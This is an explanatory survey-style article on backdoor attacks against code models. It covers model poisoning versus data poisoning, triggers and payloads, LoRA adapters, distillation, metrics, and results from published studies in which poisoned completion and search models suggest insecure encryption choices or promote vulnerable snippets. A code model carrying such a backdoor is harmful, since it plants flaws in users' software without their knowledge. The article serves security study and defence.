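# Model poisoning of code models during fine-tuning: threat models, stealth and distillation

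## Code models, fine-tuning and backdoors

A code model is a neural network that completes, generates, searches, summarises or edits program code. Programmers use these models in their editors, for code search and as autonomous agents that edit whole projects. Few of them train a model from scratch. Most use a model that somebody else has trained, often one that a stranger has adapted and put on a public website, and they judge it by how well it does its job.

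In model poisoning, the attacker controls some or all of the training process, or changes the finished network directly, to hide a behaviour in it that stays dormant until a certain cue appears in the input. In data poisoning, the attacker can only place examples in data that someone else trains on. A poisoned code model might, for example, suggest vulnerable code when it sees the cue. The attack works only if the model otherwise performs normally, because people are unlikely to adopt a model that codes badly. BadCS, an attack on code search published in 2023, used knowledge distillation, a standard training technique, to preserve normal performance.

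### What goes in and what comes out

A completion model takes the code around a programmer's cursor and generates a continuation one token at a time. Tokens are short pieces of text, such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one and appends it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described an early example, Codex, which OpenAI made by training a GPT language model further on public code from GitHub. A version of Codex powered the editor assistant GitHub Copilot. Many completion models can also fill a gap when they receive the code on both sides of it. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) compares this task to autocompletion in an editor, since programmers mostly work in the middle of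 existing files.

Other code models return a label or a score. For example, a defect detector labels a function "faulty" or "sound", and a clone detector predicts whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

A code search model takes a question in plain language and returns existing code snippets, best match first. It turns the question and every snippet into vectors, lists of numbers that work like positions in space. Training moves a question's vector closer to the vectors of snippets that answer it and away from the others. At search time, the software ranks snippets by how similar their vectors are to the question's, so changing a snippet's vector can change its rank. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and three snippets have vectors (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matching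 numbers and adding the products gives similarities of 0.96, 0.80 and 0, so the first snippet ranks highest.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model inside a loop. The agent receives a request, such as a bug report. At each turn the model can return a tool call, an instruction to read or write a file, run a shell command or run the tests. The surrounding program carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the agent reaches its goal or a stopping condition. An agent's output therefore includes actions on a computer as well as text.

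Agents also search code, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CORE-Bench* that current agents rely heavily on command-line tools that list files and match text. A backdoor in a search model therefore probably reaches today's agents less directly than it reaches a person typing into a search box. The paper also found that vector search does much worse on the agents' version of the problem. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong model, scored 71.7 out of 100 on conventional code search, by a measure that rewards putting relevant snippets near the top of the first ten results. It scored 20.3 when it had to find the places in a project that a requested change would touch.

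### Fine-tuning, adapters and open weights

Developers usually build a code model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict tokens that are hidden or come next in a very large, general body of text and code. In fine-tuning, it is trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The largest current language models have more than a trillion weights and are pre-trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

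Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive even for models with tens of billions of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Take one of the model's weight matrices, $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves it alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is a small number. The adapted model then uses

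$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, the two thin matrices together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The small file is called an adapter. A user can load it alongside the original model, or add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and save the sum, which has the same shape and size as $W_0$.

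Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on instruction-following and reasoning data. Despite the adapter's small size, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but it fell behind when the dataset exceeded what the adapter could store.

Outsiders can fine-tune many models because the developers release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it, fine-tune it and publish the new version. "There's really no need to build one from scratch," according to *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi AI university. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) report over 250 million downloads for the top four models on Hugging Face, a public hub for models and datasets, and wide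 use of third-party adaptations. According to *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, open-weight models are now good enough for people to run capable agents on their own machines and to replace the original model with a community fine-tune. People who make this replacement are trusting whoever last trained the model, and they may know nothing about that person.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

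Suppose someone fine-tunes a code completion model to behave normally on almost every file. But when the comment at the top of a file mentions a lighthouse, the model ends its suggestion with a comment wishing the reader fair weather. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor. The mention of a lighthouse is the trigger, the feature of the input that activates the backdoor, and the fair-weather comment is the payload, the output or action it produces. A model with a backdoor is called poisoned, and a comparable model trained without one is called clean. In real attacks on code models, the trigger can be a variable name, a piece of code that never runs or a word in a comment, according to *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers.

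If an ordinary program behaved like this, a reviewer could find the line in its source code that checks for the word "lighthouse". A model has no such line because its file contains matrices of numbers, each number contributes a little to many outputs, and the condition exists only as a pattern spread across them. Running the model on test inputs helps only if one of them contains the trigger.

An auditor who also has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model to see exactly what changed, but most of the change concerns the ordinary task. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover a trigger by scoring every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change acted on it. The raw scores were nearly useless because they mostly reflected the original model; the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the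 same model correlated at 0.78. Khilar then measured how far each token's score was above its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes. After this correction, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two language models with a few hundred million weights each.

So weights are not completely opaque, but inspecting them reveals far less than reading source code does. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered inputs, so the method had found a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. An attacker who knew the scoring rule could also train the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar makes no claim about models with much more than a billion weights, and most code models in use today are larger than that.

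### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers use a few standard metrics to describe a poisoned model. The table gives invented results for the lighthouse model and a clean model. Both attempt the same 200 programming problems twice, once as written and once with a mention of a lighthouse in the opening comment. Each problem comes with unit tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and check its results.

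| Out of 200 problems | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Without trigger: first answer passes the unit tests | 124 | 122 |
| Without trigger: first answer contains the payload | 0 | 1 |
| With trigger: first answer passes the unit tests | 123 | 121 |
| With trigger: first answer contains the payload | 0 | 188 |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Here it is 188 out of 200, or 94%. In symbols, for a model $f$, inputs $x_1$ to $x_M$, a function $T$ that inserts the trigger and a payload $y^\star$,

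$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[f(T(x_i)) = y^\star\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the output is the payload and 0 if it is not.

If the payload of a poisoned defect detector is the verdict "sound", a test set full of sound code would produce a high attack success rate even without a backdoor. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) deals with this by testing its classifiers only on examples whose true label differs from the attacker's target. It also reports how often a model trained without poisoning gives the target answer. Without such a baseline, an attack success rate is hard to interpret, at least when a clean model might produce the payload by itself.

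The false activation rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears, here 1 in 200, or 0.5%. A high rate would expose the backdoor, because ordinary users would keep running into the payload. Small test sets give little information about rare events, since even 0 in 200 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%. *BadMoE* (2025), a study of backdoors in language models, measured false activations on 2,464 untriggered inputs, including chat prompts, long documents and programming problems, and ran the unpoisoned models on them for comparison.

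A sharper test uses inputs that almost contain the trigger, such as a windmill in place of the lighthouse. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using a harmless payload that switched the model from English to German. They measured how often the model stayed in English when the prompt contained a phrase that resembled the trigger.

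Clean performance is how well a model does its ordinary task on inputs without the trigger. The measure can be accuracy for a defect detector, or the rank of the right snippet for a search model. For a model that writes programs, it is usually pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first answer passes the unit tests. The poisoned model's pass@1 is 122 out of 200, or 61%, against 62% for the clean model. The one-point gap is well within chance variation, since a pass rate near 60% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

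Chen and colleagues, in the Codex work, preferred unit tests to comparison with a reference answer because many different programs can be correct. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. To reduce noise they drew $n$ answers per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers would pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

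For $k = 1$ the bracket is $c/n$. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 hand-written problems in the HumanEval set, with one answer per problem. The best models now solve over 95%, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*.

In the third row of the table, where the trigger is present, the poisoned model still passes the tests on 121 problems, although 188 of its answers carry the payload. Pass@1 does not detect the payload because unit tests check only what a program computes, and an extra comment does not change that.

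### Knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation means training one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers usually use it to get a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one but takes less compute to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the technique its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

In ordinary training, each example has a single correct label, and every other answer counts as equally wrong. A teacher's output contains more information because it scores every answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier assigns a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times greater than the one for a carrot. These ratios carry information about which things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone does not. In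 code, a teacher might predict the next token in a file-handling line as "read" with probability 0.90, "readlines" with 0.09 and "delete" with 0.01. The student then learns that "readlines" would have been a reasonable choice and "delete" a strange one. For a search model, the scores can be the teacher's similarities between one question and many snippets.

Very small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each answer and then converts the scores into probabilities:

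$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$, which is unrelated to the trigger function above, is normally 1. At $T = 2$, the teacher's probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the two less likely answers count for more. The student trains at the same raised temperature and returns to $T = 1$ afterwards. Where correct labels exist, the training objective usually has a second term that rewards the student for predicting them, and a weight balances the labels against the teacher's outputs.

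Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) recounts that a student with the same architecture as its teacher can outperform it.

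A student can also learn things that its training examples never show. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student could learn about the digit only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. After they corrected the student's overall bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

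## What the attacker controls: model poisoning and data poisoning

The lighthouse backdoor could get into a code model by two routes. In model poisoning, an attacker fine-tunes a model until it has the backdoor, then publishes it and relies on people adopting a stranger's model. In data poisoning, an attacker fills public repositories with files in which a lighthouse comment comes before a wish for fair weather, and relies on a trusted developer to collect and train on them. The two finished models might behave identically, but a defence against one route can be useless against the other.

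### Two definitions

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) compare the two attacks on code completion models. Their model poisoner manipulates the model directly, in their experiments by fine-tuning it on crafted files. This requires something involved in training or delivering the model to be untrustworthy, such as a cloud server that runs the training, an outside supplier or the editor plugin that contains the model. Their data poisoner can only add files to the open-source repositories that the developer trains on, and the developer carries out the training honestly.

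Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the attacker's crafted examples, and Train the whole procedure that turns data into weights $\theta$, including the architecture, the objective and the optimiser. In data poisoning,

$$\theta = \text{Train}_{\text{victim}}(D \cup P),$$

and the attacker chooses only $P$. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* states this condition strictly: the attacker "controls nothing else", and the victim does not know which examples are poisoned. In model poisoning,

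$$\theta = \text{Train}_{\text{attacker}}(D \cup P),$$

and the attacker chooses everything on the right-hand side, or skips the training and edits $\theta$ directly.

Poisoned examples appear in both formulas, so finding some does not show which attack took place. Schuster and colleagues crafted files in much the same way for both attacks, although the data poisoner needed more of them to reach a specific group of users. The attacks differ in who ran the training. Fendley and colleagues make the same distinction, but they found that researchers use "poisoning" inconsistently, some only for altered data and others for altered training as well. They add that many data-poisoning studies assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, so that the researchers can test the attack against it. These attacks still count as data poisoning because the attacker doesn't control the procedure.

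Attacks also differ widely in what the attacker must do once the model is in use, which neither definition covers. Even an attack that is easy to plant can be hard to use. Schuster and colleagues' attacker needs no access at that point, because the trigger is something programmers write anyway. An attacker whose trigger is an unusual piece of code has to get that code into the model's input. In code search, this means adding a snippet that contains the trigger to the collection that people search.

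### Knowledge, control and stage

In *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 79 papers and turned the distinction into a taxonomy. They asked what the attacker knows about the victim's task and model, whether the attacker can alter the training data, and whether the attacker controls some or all of the training. They also split model poisoning by the stage at which it happens.

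| Attack | Knows the victim's task | Knows the victim's model | Can alter training data | Controls training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | no | no | yes | no |
| Prompt-instruction poisoning | no | no | yes | no |
| Model poisoning at fine-tuning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model poisoning at pre-training | no | yes | yes | yes |

Prompt-instruction poisoning applies to large models that learn to follow instructions, some of which come from third parties. By the table's criteria, it is a kind of data poisoning. The two kinds of model poisoning differ only in the first column. An attacker who poisons a model during pre-training cannot foresee which tasks later users will fine-tune it for, so the backdoor has to work without that knowledge.

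The "no" entries for data poisoning are a little too strict. Schuster and colleagues' data poisoner doesn't need to know the exact architecture, but must know that the model completes code. Knowing whether the model reads comments also helps, and anyone can find that out by using the product.

Yang and colleagues also separate availability attacks, which make a model less usable, from integrity attacks, which make it give the attacker's chosen output. They class Schuster and colleagues' work as an availability attack because its triggers are natural patterns in ordinary code. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses a more standard criterion, by which an availability attack lowers overall performance and an integrity attack preserves it while corrupting specific outputs. Schuster and colleagues' work is an integrity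 attack by this criterion, because their poisoned models kept nearly all their accuracy and suggested insecure code in chosen places.

### Why the 5% limit binds only data poisoning

According to Yang and colleagues, a realistic data poisoner should stay below 5% of the victim's training set, because outsiders can rarely place more than that and a larger amount is easier to notice. They cite Grosse and colleagues, who surveyed 271 industrial practitioners and concluded that academic attacks assume the attacker can alter an impractically large share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where the attacker can reach only 1% of the data. The 5% figure is best treated as a rule of thumb for how much data an attacker can reach.

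The share matters because it determines how strongly the poison pulls on the weights. Training reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error, and an ordinary procedure averages the loss over all examples. If poisoned examples make up a share $p$ of the data, the victim unknowingly minimises

$$(1-p)\,L_D(\theta) + p\,L_P(\theta),$$

where $L_D$ is the average loss on the clean examples and $L_P$ the average loss on the poisoned ones. At $p = 0.05$, the poison gets one twentieth of the weight. Chen and colleagues, in their review of attacks on code models, give a different objective for model poisoning:

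$$L_D(\theta) + L_P(\theta).$$

Here the two averages count equally, however few poisoned examples there are. An attacker who runs the training can set this balance and choose which examples the model sees and how often. A cap on the poisoned share would not restrict this attacker, so Yang and colleagues do not apply one. Instead, they hold the model poisoner to the performance-preserving requirement, under which the model must still work normally on inputs without the trigger.

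Some data-poisoning studies exceed the cap. Yang and colleagues cite two that poison 5–20% and 5–12% of the data, and call those rates impractical. But a percentage may be the wrong measure for very large training sets. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on far more data. If that holds for code models, an attacker could succeed by poisoning far less than 5% of the training data.

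### Hard cases

Suppose a company hires a contractor to fine-tune a model on its private code. If the company supplies clean data and the contractor runs the training, a backdoor that the contractor adds is model poisoning, and the clean data give no protection. If the contractor only assembles a dataset and the company does the training, the attack is data poisoning. The 5% limit makes little sense in this second case, because it describes an outsider among thousands of contributors, and the contractor may have supplied every example. The contractor still has to keep the poisoned examples from being noticed if the company inspects the data.

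A malicious LoRA adapter is a form of model poisoning because the attacker directly chooses part of the final weights. Those weights are $W = W_0 + BA$, where $W_0$ comes from the original model and $B$ and $A$ come from the adapter. A user who downloads $W_0$ from the original developer and confirms that the file is genuine can still end up with a poisoned model by loading a stranger's $B$ and $A$.

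An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset is a data poisoner, even if they control every example in it, because the developers who use it still decide what to filter out, what to mix in and how to train. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes the usual sequence, in which attackers create or modify repositories and developers then collect the code themselves or reuse a dataset that a third party has released. If the attacker also trains a model on the dataset and publishes the model, anyone who adopts it faces model poisoning.

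The definitions fit least well when the victim fine-tunes an already poisoned model on clean data. In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that a malicious provider poisons a model during pre-training and uploads it to a public hub. A user then downloads and fine-tunes it, with no influence from the attacker. This is still model poisoning because the attacker ran the pre-training, and the user can't prevent it by choosing fine-tuning data carefully.

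The user might fine-tune the model for a task with different labels, so the attacker in this scenario cannot just teach it to answer "sound" when the trigger appears. Li and colleagues instead trained the model to map every input with a given trigger to the same internal vector. A classifier that the user later trains on top of the model therefore tends to give all these inputs the same label. For tasks that generate code, they trained the model to insert, delete or alter a statement when a trigger was present. They also kept its vectors for clean inputs close to those of a frozen clean model, a technique closely related to knowledge distillation. They tested PLBART and CodeT5 on five tasks and report that the backdoors survived clean fine-tuning while ordinary performance held up. But to exploit such a backdoor, the attacker must be able to send inputs to the user's finished application.

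*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, reports a similar result for code encoders, models that convert code into vectors for other tasks to use. Across three models and three tasks, the average attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was 91.62%, and performance fell by 1.26%. The paper justifies this threat model by arguing that attackers can seldom poison a user's fine-tuning data, whereas anyone can release an encoder. Defences that screen the user's data would not detect the attack, because that data is clean. However, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeBERT-type encoders are small by current standards, and it is uncertain whether such a backdoor would survive heavier fine-tuning of a much larger model.

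### Which attack did Wan and colleagues study?

In 2022, Wan, Zhang and colleagues published a backdoor attack on code search in *You See What I Want You to See*. Later authors classify it differently. Yang and colleagues call it model poisoning at the fine-tuning stage, while *BadCS* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a direct application of ordinary poisoning of training samples.

Wan and colleagues' threat model supports the second reading, because their attacker adds crafted files to public repositories "without any access to the training process". Chen and colleagues accordingly list the work as data poisoning. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) in effect treat it the same way in *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, where they adopt the same attacker for their own attack and specify that the attacker has no control over training and need not know the architecture.

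The mistake is understandable, because one of the three models that Wan and colleagues attacked, CodeBERT, was already pre-trained, and they poisoned its fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues are therefore right about the training stage for that model, but the stage does not determine who controls the training. The confusion probably also arises because researchers who test data poisoning must act as both the attacker who crafts the examples and the victim who trains on them.

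The experiments go beyond the threat model in one respect. Wan and colleagues used a training set of about 412,000 Python functions with descriptions, so even 5% of it is more than 20,000 functions. In their strongest setting, they put the trigger into every training example whose description contained a chosen word, about 6% of the total. An outsider who can only add files probably could not alter everyone else's examples. In the simplest of the three models, the share of target snippets that reached the top five results rose from 11% to 73% as the poisoned share went from 4.7% to 6.2%. The attack is data poisoning by definition, but its best result needs more access than a data poisoner would probably have.

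Moving this one paper leaves few others in the model poisoning category. Yang and colleagues list only two integrity attacks at the fine-tuning stage, this one and BadCS. Chen and colleagues count 16 papers on backdoor attacks against code models up to August 2024. Thirteen study data poisoning and four study model poisoning, with Schuster and colleagues in both groups. One of the four, PELICAN, searches for backdoors that arose by accident in ordinary training, so it involves no attacker poisoning the model. The other three are Schuster and colleagues, BadCS, and Li and colleagues.

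### How realistic is the threat?

Attackers have the opportunity to poison models because programmers and companies rely on open-weight models, community fine-tunes and adapters trained by strangers. Schuster and colleagues give one reason this could appeal to an attacker. In a well-run software project, every line of production code has a named author and a reviewer, but weights come from continuous training, and teams typically do not track their history in the same way. If someone swaps one weight file for another, reviewers have no readable change to examine.

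Security bodies treat poisoning as a real risk. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a joint entry for "Data and Model Poisoning" in its 2025 top ten for applications of language models. A separate entry on the supply chain covers tampered models and malicious adapters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and discusses both as supply-chain attacks on generative models. These classifications help organisations decide what to check, but they are not evidence of how often anyone attempts such an attack.

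The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT. In July 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open general-purpose language model, so that it gave a false answer to a factual question and otherwise behaved normally, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. According to Mithril's own title, the purpose was to spread fake news, although Yang and colleagues present it as the distribution of a poisoned code model. PoisonGPT is good evidence that a stranger can put a tampered model on a public hub, but it provides no evidence about whether programmers would adopt a tampered code model or accept its suggestions.

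Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a code model in real use. Grosse and colleagues mention reports of poisoning in deployed machine-learning systems, but not in code models. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, since a successful backdoor would be hard to notice. In their account of PELICAN, Chen and colleagues describe exploitable backdoors that came from flaws in the data or the training, so an investigator who found a trigger would still have to show that somebody had put it there.

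A sceptic can reply that attackers have easier options. They can publish a malicious software package, or hide a program in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the file. Security researchers have found such files on Hugging Face. Neither method requires machine learning, and both give the attacker control of a computer straight away. A poisoned code model succeeds only if people adopt it, the trigger appears, a programmer accepts the suggestion and the vulnerable code survives review. Grosse and colleagues note that attackers generally weigh the resources an attack needs against its benefits. Schuster and colleagues concede part of the objection, since someone who controls a closed-source plugin can insert a backdoor directly into its code.

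Their answer concerns open-source tools, where other developers may notice and remove such code, while a change to the weights is much harder to read. For the attacker, a poisoned model also has some advantages over a malicious package. The vulnerability ends up in the victim's own code, under the name of the programmer who accepted it, and may look like an ordinary mistake. Schuster and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can target only one project's files, so other users are less likely to find it by chance.

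The objection shows that an ordinary criminal who wants quick access to many machines is unlikely to choose model poisoning first. It is much weaker for a patient attacker who wants a lasting flaw in one organisation's software, at least if that organisation reviews code carefully but downloads weights with little scrutiny.

Researchers also disagree about which route is worse. Chen and colleagues consider model poisoning the greater threat, because the attacker can manipulate the training itself and then release the result on an open platform. Schuster and colleagues emphasise that data poisoning has a much broader attack surface, since a completion model trains on thousands of repositories and any of their owners can contribute poison. Both points are correct. Model poisoning gives the attacker almost complete influence over the model, but the attacker then has to persuade people to use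 it. With data poisoning, a trusted developer distributes the model and the attacker has many opportunities to insert poison, but little influence over the result.

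## What the hidden behaviour does: unsafe code and hijacked functionality

The fair-weather comment in the lighthouse example is harmless, but a real attacker would want a harmful payload. Yang and colleagues name two aims in their survey. The first is to make the model write or suggest code with a security weakness, such as an outdated encryption setting. The second, which they call hijacking functionality, is to replace the model's answer to its task with one the attacker chose. For example, a defect detector labels faulty code "sound", a search model ranks the attacker's snippet first, or a summariser describes a function falsely.

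A hijacked answer does harm through the decisions people base on it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, give the example of companies that use models to summarise proposed code changes for reviewers. If a change contains the trigger, a false summary could persuade a reviewer to merge unsafe code. They tested data poisoning on three small summarisers, using one fixed sentence as the payload. With 20 poisoned examples in a training set of 300,000, the attack success rate was above 80%. This measurement is convincing because a clean model would almost never produce that sentence by chance. But the sentence was unrelated to the code, so an attentive reviewer might notice it. An otherwise accurate summary that left out the flaw would be more dangerous, and success with a fixed sentence is weak evidence that a backdoor could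 produce such a summary.

### Code search serves both aims

A search model only ranks existing snippets, so any backdoor in it hijacks functionality. But if a programmer copies a vulnerable snippet that the backdoor promoted, the result is the same as if a completion model had suggested it. Sun and colleagues show this with a real snippet whose publicly documented flaw lets an outsider make a web application stop responding. For a question about checking web addresses, a clean model ranked the snippet thirteenth and their poisoned model ranked it first. The trigger was harmless, since the flaw was already in the snippet.

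Yang and colleagues classify Wan and colleagues' attack as unsafe code, and Qi and colleagues' BadCS as hijacked functionality, although both attacks manipulate the rankings of code search models. One attack can fit both categories, because "hijacked functionality" describes what the model does and "unsafe code" describes what ends up in the victim's program. It is therefore clearer to state the model's changed output and the resulting harm separately.

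### Insecure suggestions from completion models

Schuster and colleagues pursued the first aim with two completion models, both small by current standards. Pythia, a design that Microsoft had used in an editor extension, reads a program as a tree of syntax elements and completes only attributes, such as the name that follows a dot. The other model was based on GPT-2, has a little over 100 million weights and reads a program as plain text. Schuster and colleagues trained both on 2,800 popular Python projects, then tried to make them suggest three insecure choices:

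- ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately. Identical blocks produce identical output, so patterns in the data remain visible.
- SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections that lets an attacker between the two ends steal secrets. Its name in Python differs by one digit from that of a common safe option.
- Too few iterations when a program turns a password into an encryption key, which makes it cheap to guess the password.

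Programmers already make all three mistakes, so the suggestions look plausible. The trigger was the point in the code where a programmer has to choose.

An untargeted attack affects every file that contains such a point. For the targeted version, Schuster and colleagues looked for text that distinguished one project's files from others, such as a standard header. They then trained the model to suggest the insecure option in files with that text and a secure one elsewhere. The table gives the share of test cases in which the GPT-2 model's top suggestion was the insecure option. This share was below 4% in every case for the clean model.

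| Attack and files tested | Insecure option | Model poisoning | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, all files | ECB | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Untargeted, all files | SSLv3 | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Untargeted, all files | Few iterations | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| Targeted, chosen project | ECB | 73.6% | 49.5% |
| Targeted, chosen project | SSLv3 | 69.6% | 46.3% |
| Targeted, chosen project | Few iterations | 71.5% | 37.7% |
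| Targeted, other projects | ECB | 0.3% | 22.0% |
| Targeted, other projects | SSLv3 | 0.8% | 25.0% |
| Targeted, other projects | Few iterations | 0.1% | 25.4% |

Schuster and colleagues also measured confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the insecure option. In almost all cases, model poisoning raised it from 0–20% to 30–100%. The main exception was the untargeted ECB attack on Pythia, where it rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%, although ECB appeared among the top five suggestions every time. For ECB and SSLv3, the researchers removed every completion that was impossible at that point in the code and rescaled the probabilities of the rest, so a reported confidence of 100% can overstate the model's original probability.

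Untargeted data poisoning was nearly as good at putting the insecure option first, but the model's confidence in it was lower. For the low iteration count, confidence reached 24.5%, against 100% with model poisoning. The targeted attacks differed more. With data poisoning, programmers in other projects also got the insecure suggestion in about a quarter of cases. With model poisoning they almost never did, and for SSLv3 they got it less often than from the clean model. An auditor who tested that model on unrelated code could conclude that it was safer than the original. The targeted comparison is rough, because it uses ten projects for model poisoning and nine for data poisoning, and because the pattern was reversed for SSLv3 in Pythia (58.2% in the chosen projects with model poisoning, 96.7% with data poisoning).

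Data poisoning preserved clean performance better than model poisoning. Schuster and colleagues measured this as how often the programmer's real choice was among the model's top five suggestions. The clean GPT-2 model scored 92.7% and Pythia 88.5%, and after data poisoning they scored 92.6–92.9% and 88.5–88.8%. Model poisoning usually lowered the score by less than one point, and at most by 1.6 points for GPT-2 and 2 for Pythia. This is probably because a data-poisoned model learns from the whole clean corpus along with the poison, whereas the model poisoner here fine-tuned a finished model on crafted files alone. Schuster and colleagues note that a model poisoner with the original training data could avoid the loss by retraining from scratch, but the backdoor would then be weaker.

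### Vulnerable code through search results

Wan and colleagues used a hijacked ranking to deliver flawed code. One flaw was failing to close a file, which is closer to a bug than a security hole. The other passed user text to the operating system's command line, which can let an outsider run commands on the machine. Training on the poisoned data led the models to associate a common word in the description with the trigger, a few lines of code that never run. An attacker could then add the trigger to a flawed snippet and expect it to rank higher for questions containing that word.

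To measure this, Wan and colleagues added the trigger to snippets from the middle of the ranking. In the table below, position is the average percentage of the list ranked above these snippets. Search quality is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right snippet, which is 1 for a perfect model. The figures are for the most heavily poisoned training set.

| Model | Position before | Position after | Reached top five | Search quality before | Search quality after |
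|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 50.4% | 4.4% | 73.0% | 0.191 | 0.164 |
| Transformer | 48.9% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 0.578 | 0.577 |
| CodeBERT | 43.8% | 29.1% | 0.0% | 0.929 | 0.918 |

The attack worked best on the model that was worst at search. That model scored 0.191, about what it would get if it always ranked the right answer fifth, and few people would choose it over CodeBERT. None of the snippets reached the top five in CodeBERT, the only pre-trained model of the three. With a different target word, their average position improved to 13.8%, which is still only around 138th in a list of 1,000.

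Wan and colleagues attribute CodeBERT's resistance to its pre-training. That explanation is at best incomplete, since Sun and colleagues attacked CodeBERT with a different kind of trigger, a small change to a name, and report moving vulnerable snippets into the top 11%. Starting from the middle of the list also makes the attack harder than necessary. Most snippets there have little to do with the question, while an attacker could write one that answers it well and has to move up only a little. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, the snippet moved from ninth place to first. They exclude companies' private collections because an outsider has no access to them.

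### Why one survey calls Schuster's attack an availability attack

Yang and colleagues call Schuster and colleagues' attack an availability attack partly because its triggers are natural and partly because the poisoned models suggest "unusable code with vulnerabilities". The attack does make the model less usable, since nobody can rely on a completion model that gives dangerous advice whenever a program needs encryption. But the second reason would make every backdoor an availability attack, because every backdoor makes the model unreliable when its trigger is present.

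Sorting attacks by their triggers can put two backdoors that do the same damage into different categories. For example, one might suggest a weak encryption mode at every encryption call, while the other suggests the same mode only beside a strange variable name. The word "unusable" is also wrong for code that runs and passes its tests. In security, a loss of availability usually means that something stops working and people notice. Schuster and colleagues' attack depends on nobody noticing, so the usual label, integrity attack, fits it better.

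### Do programmers accept insecure suggestions?

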